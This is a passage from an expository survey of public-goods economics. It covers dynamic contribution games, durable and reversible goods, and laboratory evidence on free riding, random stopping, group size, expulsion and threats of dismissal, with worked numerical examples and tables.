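The paper then considers rules that depend on past reports. If a participant is infinitely patient and their valuation changes independently each round, such rules let the designer punish lies that change how often each valuation is reported. Suppose a radio member's valuation should be 12 in half of the years. The designer can easily catch a member who reports 12 only one year in ten, but not one who reports 12 when the truth is 4 and 4 when it is 12. A dynamic mechanism therefore only has to make lies that preserve the expected frequencies unprofitable.

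If people can also pay money, this advantage disappears. Whenever no such swapping of reports is profitable, some prices make honesty the best choice in a single round, so static and dynamic mechanisms can implement exactly the same decisions. This result assumes that payments can take any value, so it does not rule out the gain in the radio example, where the difficulty was covering the cost without making anyone want to leave.

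### Valuations that last

That gain depends on members expecting their luck to change. Suppose that, with probability *p*, a member's valuation next year is the same as this year's, and that otherwise it is a fresh draw. A member who values the service at 4 today then expects to go on losing for longer. If someone who stops paying loses the service at once, everyone pays only if

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4-3p}.$$

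| Chance that a valuation carries over | Lowest δ if refusers lose the service at once | Lowest δ if they lose it from next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 100% | none | none |

If valuations never change, a member who values the service at 4 loses 1 every year by paying 5, and no future gain makes up for it. The designer has to charge such members 4 or less, and the others can claim to be one of them every year. Without exclusion, a large group does no better than in the single-year case.

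Quotas fail for the same reason. A person who always has a strong preference for *a* has to misreport their preference in 75 of the 100 decisions, because the quota assumes that preferences even out. Permanent valuations also make an honest report more costly. Unless the designer can promise not to use the information, a member who admits to 12 in the first year may face a higher bill in every later year. The dynamic pivot mechanism is unaffected, because it allows for lasting valuations and never charges people more than their effect on others. However, somebody outside the group still has to pay for the good.

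## Public goods that build up over time

If a member of the radio group stops paying, the group can punish that member by not buying next year's service. If the group had built a bridge instead, the member could still cross it. Economists call a good durable if it outlasts the round in which people pay for it. Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, observe that nearly all economically important public goods take years to accumulate and then provide benefits for a long time.

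Suppose the public good is durable and each of the four token players has 10 tokens in all, instead of 10 a round. Each token in the pot pays out for ever, and those payments are worth a total of 0.4 today to each person. If all four are due to put in their 10 tokens at once, a person who keeps theirs gets 22 instead of 16, as before. But the other three have already spent their tokens, so they can't respond by withholding later contributions. Nobody will contribute under this arrangement, however patient they are.

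### Taking turns without commitment

Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, studied two partners who take turns paying towards a project until they complete it. Neither can commit to future payments or recover past ones. The game has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium path, on which the partners may leave a worthwhile project unfinished.

Suppose, for example, that two neighbours take turns contributing to a bridge that is worth 12 to each of them once it is complete, and that δ is 0.9. If no more than 1.2 is missing, the neighbour whose turn it is will finish the bridge, because waiting a round for the other to do it would lose 1.2 in delayed benefits. If more is missing, this neighbour can pay all but the last 1.2 and leave that to the other. This saves 1.2 but loses 1.2 through the delay, so it is no better than finishing the bridge alone. The same is true of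 longer sequences in which each pays a little in turn. Starting a bridge that costs 15 is therefore as bad for either neighbour as paying the full 15 for a benefit of 12, so neither starts it, even though it is worth 24 to them together.

Admati and Perry found that the outcome is efficient if partners pledge money and pay only once the pledges cover the cost, as with a provision point. Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews showed in 2000 that a deadline can also help. With a last date for contributions, two sufficiently patient partners in Admati and Perry's setting always complete the project. On the last turn, a neighbour will pay almost 12 rather than lose the bridge, so the other can pay a little over 3 beforehand and expect the last payer to cover the rest.

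### Many small gifts

The larger result in Marx and Matthews's *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* is for groups in which everyone can contribute in every round. If people give in small instalments, and each gives the next one only if the others gave the last, everyone always has a further contribution to withhold if someone stops giving.

In the durable token game, suppose that each person's gift is a fixed fraction *q* of their previous one, and that everybody stops for good if anyone misses a gift. Nobody gains by missing a gift if

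$$\delta q \;\ge\; \frac{1-a}{(n-1)\,a},$$

where *a* is the lifetime value of a token to each person. The right-hand side is the critical discount factor from the ordinary repeated game, 0.5 for these four people. With δ = 0.9, each gift must be at least 0.556 of the one before. The four can start with 4.44 tokens each, then give 2.47, 1.37 and so on, and have 90 per cent of the 40 tokens in the pot after four rounds. A person who skipped the first gift would save 2.67 on it and another 2.67 on the later ones, but lose 5.33 worth of other people's later gifts, so they would just break even.

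The gifts never stop altogether, because a known last gift would be one that nobody had a reason to make. How much this gradualness costs depends on the time between gifts. Here are the figures for an interest rate of 5 per cent a year:

| Time between gifts | δ | Each person's first gift | Each person's total gain (6 if all gave at once) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 years | 0.60 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 2.1 years | 0.90 | 4.44 | 5.33 |
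| 0.2 years | 0.99 | 4.95 | 5.94 |

Shorter rounds and a lower interest rate both raise δ, but a lower interest rate also raises the value of a token. If a token gives each person 0.02 a year, it is worth 0.4 to them at an interest rate of 5 per cent but 1 at 2 per cent, and then people would be willing to contribute alone. Matthews (2008), in *Achievable Outcomes in Smooth Dynamic Contribution Games*, therefore warns against interpreting such results as being about low interest rates, because a durable good may have no free rider problem when rates are low.

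If completing the project brings an extra benefit, people can be willing to give even if giving must end on a fixed date. Suppose there is no discounting and each person gets a bonus of 0.6 when the pot reaches 40 tokens. In the last round, a person will give at most 1 token to secure the bonus. In the round before, they will give at most 2, because skipping that gift would also lose them the others' last gifts. Going back further, the limit is 4, then 8. Four rounds are enough, with each person giving 3, 4, 2 and then 1. With only three rounds, each person would give at most 7, the pot could not reach 40, and nobody would give anything. In Marx and Matthews's settings too, people contribute in equilibrium only if there are enough rounds.

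Nearly efficient giving requires many rounds, little discounting, and people who value the project similarly. If one of the four got only 0.1 from each token, the other three's 30 tokens would be worth 3 to that person, so that person would give at most 3.3 tokens, no matter how finely the group divided the gifts.

### What gradual giving can reach

Patient people in an ordinary repeated game can sustain very lopsided agreements. Matthews shows that some of these agreements can't be sustained when the good is durable. In his example, three people each value a total of *X* units at 2√*X*. One person alone would buy 1 unit, two together would want 4, and all three would want 9.

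Suppose two people are to contribute 4.5 each and the third nothing. The two contributors would each get 1.5, more than the 1 either could get alone. If the good lasted only one round, sufficiently patient people could sustain this. With a durable good, however, both must first pass the point where each has given 2, which would leave each with 2√4 − 2 = 2 if they stopped there. Whoever is last to go beyond 2 can stop at 2 instead and keep a payoff of at least 2 forever, because contributions can't be taken back, so that person will not go on to an outcome worth 1.5.

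Matthews generalises this argument. A set of final contributions is reachable only if no group would all prefer an outcome in which they had contributed less and everyone else had contributed nothing. He calls the outcomes that pass this test the undercore. The efficient outcomes in the undercore are those in the core, which no group could improve on by itself. In the example, these are the ways of sharing 9 units in which each person gives at least 1 and at most 5. The test applies because the good is durable, so people who have reached a good position cannot lose it.

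A group whose members discount future payoffs never reaches an efficient total exactly. As the total approaches the efficient amount, another unit adds almost nothing to the group's surplus, which leaves almost nothing to reward the person who provides it. Matthews shows that the shortfall can be made negligible if rounds are short and no one would ever contribute for their own benefit alone, as in the token game. Under these conditions, people can get close to almost any outcome in the undercore almost immediately. Matthews (2013), in *Achievable outcomes of dynamic contribution games*, extends the necessary conditions for an outcome to be achievable to a wider class of games, and finds that they are sufficient in only some of the games with discounting.

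### One gift each

When people can give repeatedly, they can refuse to give and wait for others to give more. Suppose both neighbours expect nobody to pay for the 15-unit bridge. If one pays 4, the other can refuse to add anything because the first can still pay more. Each therefore expects to bear the whole cost if they pay first, so neither does.

Tajika (2019), in *Contribute once! Full efficiency in a dynamic contribution game*, removes this equilibrium by letting each person contribute only once. A neighbour who pledges 4 cannot add to it later, so the other must either pay 11 or lose a bridge worth 12. Each neighbour therefore wants to pledge first, so together they fully fund the bridge in the first round. Tajika proves that this happens in every equilibrium if there are at least as many rounds as people, whatever their discount factor. The result assumes, among other things, that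 everyone sees who has given, that the organiser collects the money only on completion or at the deadline, and that people lose at least part of their contribution if the project fails.

Tajika cites a field experiment by Kamdar and colleagues (2015), in which a charity promised donors that if they gave now, "we will never ask for another donation again". The promise doubled the initial donation. This fits the idea that people give more when they have only one chance, but donors may also have paid to avoid further letters. The promise is hard to keep because a fundraiser gains by asking again. Tajika suggests using an agency that would lose its reputation if it accepted a second gift.

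Limiting each person to one contribution works only if the bridge is useless until it is complete. In the durable token game, the same limit leads nobody to give. The last person gets nothing in return for giving, so they keep their tokens. The person before them then has nothing to gain either, and so on back to the first. Tajika notes that for goods that people can provide in any amount, earlier work found that this limit lowers the total contributed.

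### Goods that people can take back

People can sell a public art collection or overfish a stock they had allowed to recover, but they can seldom turn a road back into money. *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2014) and a 2016 study by the same economists compare reversible and irreversible investments.

In the model for the 2016 study, each of *n* people receives some units every round and divides them between private use and a stock that does not wear out. A stock of *g* pays each person 4√*g* in every round. If people respond only to the size of the stock, without punishing anyone for the past, it settles at these levels when δ is 0.75:

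| | Formula | Three people | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can take units back | (2*n*/(*n* − δ))² | 7.11 | 5.54 |
| Nobody can take units back | (2/(1 − δ))² | 64 | 64 |
| Efficient | (2*n*/(1 − δ))² | 576 | 1,600 |

In the reversible case, when a person adds a unit this round, the others add less, or take more out, next round, and the contributor gets back only 1/*n* of the unit. If nobody can take units back, each person invests as if alone, because a unit added now will still be there later.

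If the stock is reversible, a sufficiently patient group can sustain the efficient level by threatening to run the stock down to its low level after a violation. With δ at 0.75, the strategies that Battaglini and colleagues describe could sustain 520 units among three people and 1,404 among five. If the stock is irreversible, the harshest punishment is to stop adding to it. Matthews's result on discounting then implies that the group cannot sustain the efficient path. Whether irreversibility helps or hurts therefore depends on whether people use the threats available to them.

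### A test in the laboratory

Battaglini and colleagues tested this with 129 students at Caltech and Columbia. Each student received 20 units a round in groups of three and 16 in groups of five, and saw what every other member had invested. After each round, a die roll ended the game with probability one quarter, so δ = 0.75. Each student played ten games, in a new group each time. In half of the sessions, students could take units back out.

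| Group | Can people take units back? | Median stock after about ten rounds | Predicted without punishment | Efficient path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | yes | 16 | 7 | 576 |
| Five | yes | 26 | 6 | 800 |
| Three | no | 306 | 44 | 576 |
| Five | no | 350 | 42 | 800 |

When people could take units back, they at first invested far more than predicted and then withdrew much of it. About three in ten decisions were withdrawals. Stocks were no higher in the last five games than in the first five. When people couldn't withdraw units, stocks grew to several times the predicted level and grew faster in later games.

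The reversible groups had the patience needed for near-efficient cooperation but came nowhere near it. But in every treatment, people invested more after a round in which their group's average investment was high, and less after one in which some members gave much less than others. Battaglini and colleagues classed 79 per cent of participants as conditional cooperators when investment was irreversible, but only 27 per cent when it was reversible. They have no good explanation for the difference. Responding to others is weak evidence of a deliberate threat, since people who merely imitate or return favours behave the same way.

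A second experiment tested for threats more directly by having another 54 people play one-round games with various starting stocks. Their payoffs included the value that the stock would have in future rounds if nobody punished anyone. People who ignore past behavior should invest the same in both games, but only the long game has later rounds in which to carry out a threat. At stocks of 5 to 20 units, investments in the two games were statistically indistinguishable. With no stock, three-person groups invested 9.5 units each in the long game and 6.5 in the short one. At a stock of 35 units, they added 4.2 in the long game and withdrew 7.5 in the short one, but the long-game figure comes from the few groups that ever built so much. Some people apparently used threats of future punishment, but too few did so to protect a stock that anyone could withdraw from.

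### Joining when costs are private

People who know what others gain from a project learn nothing new from a delay. In *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024), each person knows only their own cost of joining. The action succeeds once a given number have joined, nobody who has joined can leave, and everyone gets the same benefit from success. People with low costs join early. When a round passes and nobody joins, those still waiting learn that the others who haven't joined have higher costs than they had thought.

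Suppose three neighbours each gain 5 if the action succeeds, and each one's cost of volunteering is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If one volunteer is enough and δ is 0.9, people with costs below about 1.2 volunteer at once and the others wait. The cut-off then rises towards 5 until somebody volunteers, so the action eventually happens if anyone's cost is below 5, and the only loss is the delay.

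Now suppose two volunteers are needed, and nobody has joined for so long that everyone knows all three costs are above 3. The chance that at least one of the other two has a cost below 5 is 49 per cent, so for someone with a cost just above 3, going first has an expected benefit of at most 2.45, which is less than the cost. If nobody expects anyone else to go first, all three wait for ever, although two people with costs of 3.5 would each gain 1.5 if both joined.

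Battaglini and Palfrey prove that when an action needs more than one volunteer but not everyone, every equilibrium has some chance of success and some chance of stopping short of the number needed, however patient people are. If the number needed grows more slowly than $n^{2/3}$, where *n* is the size of the group, large groups have equilibria in which the action succeeds almost at once. If it grows faster, everyone's expected gain falls to zero in every equilibrium as the group grows. For a group of a thousand, $n^{2/3}$ is 100, and for a group of a million it is 10,000. The expected gain from an action that needs a fixed share of the population, even 1 per cent, therefore approaches zero as the population grows.

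### Which goods leave something to withdraw

Most durable goods wear out, and upkeep gives a group something to withhold. Suppose the four token players each put in 10 tokens at the start, and then replace whatever wears out each round. Let *w* be the share that wears out, and keep a token's lifetime value at 0.4 to each person. The threat to stop all later payments deters someone from skipping the first 10 tokens if

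$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1+w}.$$

| Share of the good that wears out each round | Lowest δ at which everyone pays at the start |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.99 |
| none | impossible |

The top row is the ordinary repeated game, where people use up the good each round, as with a broadcast or a season's street cleaning. If others stop contributing after someone free-rides, that person loses the good, as under exclusion, but one round later. With a road, stopping contributions takes away only the repairs, so members must be much more patient if the group wants to build it all at once. Building in stages requires less patience.

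A mathematical proof or a vaccine formula never wears out, so the threat to stop contributing can deter free riding only while people are still producing it. The threat works best when they can divide the work into small steps that everyone sees. Once the good is finished, the group can punish a free rider only by withholding something else it has yet to provide, such as its next project. If people cannot divide the work and the group will never have another project, the threat cannot replace exclusion, and the group needs pledges that bind people before anyone contributes.

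## How people behave when repetition is the only penalty

In theory, a patient group can deter free riding by threatening to stop contributing. Economists have tested this in experiments where participants cannot exclude anyone, impose a fine or leave the group. After each round, participants see how much the group contributed and decide how much to contribute next.

### A known last round

When everyone knows which round is the last, backward induction predicts zero contributions. Ledyard's survey reports the results of a 1984 experiment by Mark Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas, in which groups of four or ten played exactly ten rounds. These are the shares of their tokens that people contributed:

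| Return to each person from a token | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43% | 26% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 67% | 57% |

Contributions fell steadily only when the return was low. At a return of 0.75, people still earned more by keeping a token than by putting it in the pot, yet contributions stayed close to 60 per cent until the end.

One explanation for the decline is that people gradually learn that free riding earns them more. In the 1984 experiment, people who had played before contributed 37 per cent on average, compared with 47 per cent for newcomers. Another explanation is that people contribute strategically, giving early to encourage others and stopping when there is little future cooperation left to protect. In 1988, James Andreoni tried to separate the two explanations by keeping some people in the same group of five for ten rounds and moving others to a new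 group every round. Only the fixed groups had a strategic reason to contribute, but their average fell from 48 to 12 per cent, while the changing groups' average fell from 51 to 24 per cent. A 1996 experiment by Rachel Croson found that fixed groups contributed more, so the comparison does not clearly favour either explanation.

### The restart effect

After the tenth round, Andreoni told participants that there was time for another set of rounds. Contributions jumped almost to their first-round level. If people had stopped contributing because they had learned that free riding earns more, they should not have started again.

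Klumpp (2010), in *Finitely Repeated Voluntary Provision of a Public Good*, shows that strategy can explain the restart if the standard theory is changed slightly. The model can assume either that people get a little satisfaction from contributing when others do, or that they are content with a payoff close to the best they could get.

The second version is easy to apply to the token game. Suppose people stick to a plan as long as no other plan would earn them more than an extra 0.06 tokens a round on average. In a single round, this allows each person to contribute only 0.1 tokens. Over ten rounds, the threat that everyone will stop contributing after a shortfall can sustain much more:

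| Round | 1 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's contribution | 10 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Someone who keeps their 0.3 tokens in round nine saves 0.18 and then loses 0.06 in round ten, a net gain of 0.12 that is just small enough to ignore. In earlier rounds, people have more future contributions to lose, so the threat of losing them can sustain larger amounts.

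A second set of rounds starts the sequence again. The model also predicts that contributions stay high for longer in longer games, as Isaac, Walker and Arlington Williams found when they compared games of 10, 40 and 60 rounds. But it predicts that contributions fall from the full endowment to almost nothing within a few rounds, whereas in experiments they usually start near half the endowment, fall more gradually and end above zero. Klumpp suggests that allowing for mistakes and milder punishments could make the predicted decline more gradual.

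Ambrus and Pathak explain the decline and the restart by a mix of selfish people and people who reciprocate what others give. The selfish members contribute early because this leads the reciprocators to contribute later. Conditional cooperation, a main subject of *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (Chaudhuri, 2025), does not require a strategic motive. If many people want to match what others give, but some give a little less, the rest reduce their contributions and the average falls. They give less because the others disappointed them, whether or not this will deter anyone. As in the durable-good experiments, contribution records alone are seldom enough to tell which motive people have.

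### A random end

To imitate discounting, experimenters let chance decide when the game ends. If the game has a one-in-six chance of ending after each round, for example, δ is 0.83. Simply not telling participants which round will be the last is not enough to sustain cooperation. When Isaac, Kenneth McCue and Charles Plott did this in a 1985 experiment, the group's payoff still fell from 50 to 9 per cent of the maximum by the fifth round.

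Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, assigned 180 students to groups of four. Each student received five tokens a round, and a token in the pot paid 0.5 to every member. Some groups knew they would play six rounds, others knew they would play 11, and the rest played until a roll of the die ended the game. Each group played only one game. With a return of 0.5, the threat to stop contributing can sustain full cooperation if δ is at least one third, and δ in the random game was well above that.

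| Average tokens contributed, out of 5 | Six rounds | Eleven rounds | Random end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2.67 | 2.53 | 2.60 |
| Round 3 | 2.42 | 2.45 | 2.92 |
| Round 6 | 1.08 | 2.07 | 2.20 |
| Round 9 | – | 1.42 | 2.44 |
| Round 11 | – | 0.48 | 2.67 |

A random end made little difference to contributions at first, but it prevented their later collapse. Over the whole game, people contributed 54 per cent of their tokens with a random end and 41 per cent with a known one. By round 11 only three of the 15 random-end groups were still playing. The groups that lasted longest had not given significantly more in the early rounds, so later contributions did not hold up simply because chance had kept the most generous groups in the game.

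Earlier experiments had found smaller differences. In *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games* (Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues, 2017), people played 15 games in groups of two or four. Each game either lasted five rounds or continued after each round with probability 0.8, so the average length was the same. Overall, the random end did not significantly change cooperation, though it raised contributions in one treatment with groups of four. Fangfang Tan and Lijia Wei (2014) compared games of exactly ten rounds with games that had a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round, in groups of five. They also found no significant difference overall, but contributions fell steeply near the known end.

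A random end therefore preserves cooperation better than it creates it. It is also unclear whether threats preserve it. If they did, people should contribute less after others have contributed less. Anderson and colleagues found this pattern in games with a known end but could not detect it in games with a random end. They may have missed it because their random-end sample was small, or because people seldom need to carry out a threat that others believe. But people following the threat strategy would not contribute about half of what they could and hardly respond to what others did.

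### The risk of going first

In the token game, full cooperation is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.5. This calculation assumes that each person is sure the others will cooperate until someone cheats, but people can't be sure of this in the first round.

Suppose each of the other three is equally likely to follow the threat strategy or never to contribute. A person who contributes in round one gives up 6 tokens, whatever the others do. They recover this only if all three others are cooperating, which has a one-in-eight chance. If so, they get 16 instead of 10 in every later round. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only if

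$$\frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;1,$$

which requires a δ of at least 0.89. Economists call this doubt about what others will do strategic uncertainty. Matthias Blonski and colleagues proposed the even-odds test for pairs, and Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, extended it to larger groups. These are the thresholds when the payoffs for a lone contributor, a lone free rider, full cooperation and no cooperation stay the same as the group grows:

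| People | δ needed if everyone trusts the others | δ needed at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.996 |

In Anderson and colleagues' random-end game, the even-odds threshold is 0.8, slightly below the actual δ of 0.83. Contributing therefore made sense only for someone who thought each of the others was at least 46 per cent likely to cooperate. This could explain why contributions settled around half even though δ was well above the level needed for full cooperation to be an equilibrium.

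Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette's 2018 survey of experiments with pairs found that people cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but that cooperation becomes common only when it is worthwhile even for people who seriously doubt their partner. How far δ, the chance of another round, must exceed the usual threshold therefore depends on the payoffs, especially a lone contributor's loss, which that threshold ignores. The survey also found that the chance of future rounds matters more when people play many games than when they play one.

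### Larger groups with the same threshold

In most group-size experiments, adding members changes the critical discount factor, but Martínez-Martínez and Normann held it fixed. Each participant played 21 games, each time in a new group of two, three, four, six or nine. They could switch between cooperating and free riding at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after a minute on average. A person earned at a rate of 14 if everyone cooperated and 10 if nobody did. In the basic version, a lone free rider earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. With four people, these payoffs have the same proportions as those in the token game when players contribute either everything or nothing.

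Across the three payoff versions, pairs cooperated 57 per cent of the time and groups of nine 13 per cent. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate, and their cooperation rates were 29 and 45 percentage points higher in the last seven games than in the first seven. Groups of four or more did not learn to cooperate. They hardly ever reached full cooperation, and they lost almost all of their partial cooperation within the first minute.

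Two of the payoff versions made cooperation less attractive. One raised the gain from free riding alone, which also raises the usual threshold from one half to two thirds, and cooperation fell by 12 percentage points. The other raised the loss from cooperating alone, which leaves the threshold unchanged, and cooperation still fell by 9 percentage points. The second drop is hard to explain without strategic uncertainty, because a person who was sure the others would cooperate would have ignored the larger loss.

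The even-odds test predicts that larger groups will cooperate less, but not by how much. Participants could react within a tenth of a second, which makes δ 0.998 per step, above the even-odds threshold for every group size. People probably took longer to notice and respond to a change. If they took five seconds, the effective δ would be about 0.92, which is above the threshold for groups of four but below it for groups of six or nine. The collapse at four suggests that people were more pessimistic than even odds, or that they did not calculate this way.

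In another treatment, participants used a slider that let them cooperate partly. Cooperation was much lower with the slider than without it, although small steps should reduce the risk of cooperating, as gifts in instalments do in the theory of durable goods. Martínez-Martínez and Normann conclude that too few people were willing to raise their contribution first.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann describe a similar experiment that Marta Boczoń and colleagues ran independently with groups of two, four and ten. In that version, cooperating paid off only if all the others cooperated, and larger groups again cooperated less.

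### Replacing the doubt with certainty

Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, removed strategic uncertainty directly. In every round, the computer divided a population of 12 participants into new anonymous groups, and the game continued with probability 0.75. Participants could not single out a free rider, but they could stop cooperating with everyone as soon as they met one. Free riding then spreads through the population faster when groups are larger, so the threat is stronger when people meet in sixes than in pairs.

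In the first set of games, one person played with 11 computer players, knowing that they followed this rule. A lone free rider earned 50 per cent more than each player earned when everyone cooperated. With those payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium in groups of six but not in pairs. People cooperated 80 per cent of the time in groups of six and 36 per cent in pairs. They evidently understood the threat, even though they had to work out its consequences themselves.

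Duffy and Xie then replaced some of the computer players with people, without changing the payoffs or the group size of six:

| People among the 12 players | Cooperation by people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 6 | 6% and 10% (two sessions) |

Cooperation was still an equilibrium in all of these games. People's first-round choices did not differ significantly between treatments, so the low cooperation rates reflect what happened after they saw how others played. Even in the sessions with six people, most choices followed the threat strategy, but mainly because someone had already free ridden and the strategy then called for everyone to stop cooperating.

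### When larger groups contribute more

In games with a known end, group size can have the opposite effect, with larger groups contributing more. In the 1984 experiment, groups of ten contributed 33 per cent of their tokens at a return of 0.3, and groups of four contributed 19 per cent. Isaac, Walker and Williams later tested groups of 40 and 100, mostly paying students in course credit, and found still higher contributions at that return. Contributions in groups of 40 fell to the level of the small groups only when the return was as low as 0.03. A token was then worth 1.2 in total to the group, the same as at a return of 0.3 in a group of four.

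These results do not conflict with those of Martínez-Martínez and Normann. An additional member increases the loss from a collapse in cooperation when the return to each person stays the same, but only adds someone who might not cooperate when the payoff from full cooperation is fixed. Duffy and Xie's participants gained from larger groups because punishment spread faster, but only while they could rely on the others.

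### Penalties that hit contributors

Withdrawing contributions also cannot target one person. Suppose three players contribute 10 tokens each, the fourth free rides, and one contributor stops in protest. The free rider's payoff falls from 22 to 18, but the two remaining contributors' payoffs fall from 12 to 8, less than the 10 each would get if both kept their tokens. The protester's payoff rises from 12 to 18. Someone who sees only the total cannot tell this protest from a second case of free riding, and has a good reason to stop as well.

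A more forgiving rule would be to keep contributing as long as at least two others do, but this gives people a reason to let the others contribute. At even odds, there is a three-in-eight chance that exactly two others follow the rule, and joining them then gains a person 2 tokens in every later round. There is a one-in-eight chance that all three do, and joining them then loses a person 6 tokens in every later round. On average, these gains and losses cancel out, so a person who joins never recovers the 6 tokens they gave up in the first round, however patient they are.

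Talking can give people a reason to expect that others will contribute, without changing the payoffs or the critical discount factor. Martínez-Martínez and Normann report that Boczoń and colleagues found that communication helped groups coordinate on cooperation. In 2014, Ryan Oprea and colleagues found that communication had a strong effect in a four-person public-good game where players could adjust their contributions continuously.

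## Expulsion, suspension and the freedom to leave

A group that can exclude a free rider from the good can punish that person while the rest keep cooperating. In theory, exclusion from the next round onwards deters free riding no better than everyone stopping their contributions, unless the excluded person also loses something besides the good. Experimenters have let groups expel free riders, suspend them for a few rounds, fine them or leave them.

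### Voting people out

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, put students in groups of 16 for 15 rounds. Each student had 10 experimental dollars a round, and each dollar contributed paid 0.2 dollars to every member. After every round but the last, members saw what each person had contributed and could vote to remove anyone. If at least half of them voted against a person, that person moved to a second group for the rest of the game. The second group played the same contribution game, but with only 5 dollars each a round and no vote. Everyone who had voted for a successful expulsion paid 0.25 dollars.

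When the same students played without expulsion, contributions fell from 67 per cent of their money in round one to 8 per cent in round 15. With expulsion, contributions started at 83 per cent and reached 98 per cent by round 12. Other groups played the expulsion game twice, and in the second game every remaining member contributed everything in rounds 10 to 13. Average earnings, including those of the expelled, were higher in each of the 12 expulsion games than in any of the four games without expulsion.

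The payoffs help to explain why contributions slipped a little in round 14 and dropped sharply in round 15, when no vote would follow. A member who contributes nothing keeps 10 dollars and loses 2 from the pot, a net gain of 8. Expulsion costs that person at least 5 dollars in every later round, because the second group has a smaller endowment. Expulsion after round 13 therefore costs at least 10 dollars, more than the gain, but expulsion after round 14 may cost only 5.

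Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe could cooperate in a finite game for the same reason, but its members voted at no cost. In this experiment a successful vote cost money, so people who cared only about their own earnings, and knew that everyone else did too, would never have voted. The threat of expulsion worked because enough members were willing to pay to remove a free rider, or because others believed they were.

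The threat of expulsion raised contributions from round one, before anyone had been expelled. People who received some votes but stayed in the group then contributed more in the next round, especially if the group had just expelled someone else. Groups that had first played without expulsion expelled an average of 4.5 of their 16 members. Groups that played two expulsion games expelled an average of 2.25 members in the first and 1.25 in the second. Groups always expelled the lowest contributor, sometimes together with the next lowest.

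Cinyabuguma and colleagues point out that contributions fell much more steeply in the last round than in experiments where people had talked beforehand or where high contributors had ended up in the same groups. They suspect that the threat of expulsion kept members from learning to trust each other. The comparison is only suggestive because it is between separate experiments with different rules.

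### Small groups that lose a contributor

When a group of 16 loses someone who would have contributed all 10 dollars, each remaining member loses only 2 dollars a round. Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005), in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, raised this loss to 6 tokens a round by using groups of six and a return of 0.6. The 96 students in Bonn played ten rounds with expulsion and ten without, in either order. Each could vote against one person a round, and half of the group's votes were enough to expel someone from a full group. An expelled person kept 10 tokens a round and received nothing from the pot.

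The remaining members contributed more than 80 per cent of their tokens after the first rounds. The average was still about 70 per cent with expelled members counted as contributing nothing. Members could gain from expelling someone even though it shrank the group, because four people who all contribute get 24 tokens each, compared with 10 each if nobody contributes.

Groups used the penalty much more than in the larger experiment. They expelled 33 of the 96 students, 16 of them in the first two rounds. Four expulsions came in the last round, when expulsion could no longer reduce its target's earnings, so some voters apparently wanted to punish for its own sake. Overall earnings rose, but the statistical evidence was weak. The journal version, Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2010), reports higher contributions in all but the first and last periods, so in these groups the threat had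 little effect until people saw that others would carry it out.

In *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment* (Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger, 2019), many groups adopted an exclusion rule even when doing so was costly, and contributions were higher with the rule than without it.

### A threat that expires

Firms often let managers dismiss workers during a trial period but not after it. Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof (2015), in *Team production benefits from a permanent fear of exclusion*, tested what happens once managers lose that power. Six workers each chose an effort level from 1 to 9, and the lowest level determined the team's output, up to a maximum of 7. Each worker earned 20 points per unit of team output and paid 10 points per unit of their own effort.

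Workers in this game have no temptation to free ride. If everyone else chooses 7, a worker who drops to 6 saves 10 points but loses 20. But effort above the team's minimum is wasted, so a worker who expects someone else to slack has a reason to slack too. The experiment tests whether the threat of dismissal removes workers' doubts about each other's effort, a problem that also seems to undermine cooperation in groups of four or more.

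The manager, who earned more when output was higher, could replace up to three workers a round at a cost of 20 points each. A dismissed worker got 30 points a round, compared with 120 in a team at full output. Participants knew the game would last between 25 and 40 rounds, but not exactly how many. In some groups the manager saw each worker's effort exactly, and in others chance raised or lowered each worker's result.

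| When the manager could dismiss a worker | Average effort in rounds 16 to 30, seen exactly | With chance errors |
|---|---|---|
| In any round | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Only in the worker's first five rounds | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Never | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Workers who got through the trial period cut their effort at once, by 1.1 units on average when the manager saw effort exactly and by 1.8 when chance affected what the manager saw. Their colleagues who were still on trial then cut theirs slightly too. By the second half of the game, the trial period made no statistically detectable difference compared with having no threat.

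The managers who could always dismiss people had to use this power early. When they saw effort exactly, all of them dismissed someone in the first rounds, but they dismissed hardly anyone after round 10. When chance also affected output, they dismissed people less readily, typically when output fell below 5 instead of 6, but they continued to do so occasionally. Some of the later dismissals may have hit workers who were merely unlucky. Occasional mistakes like this may be unavoidable if slackers can always blame bad luck.

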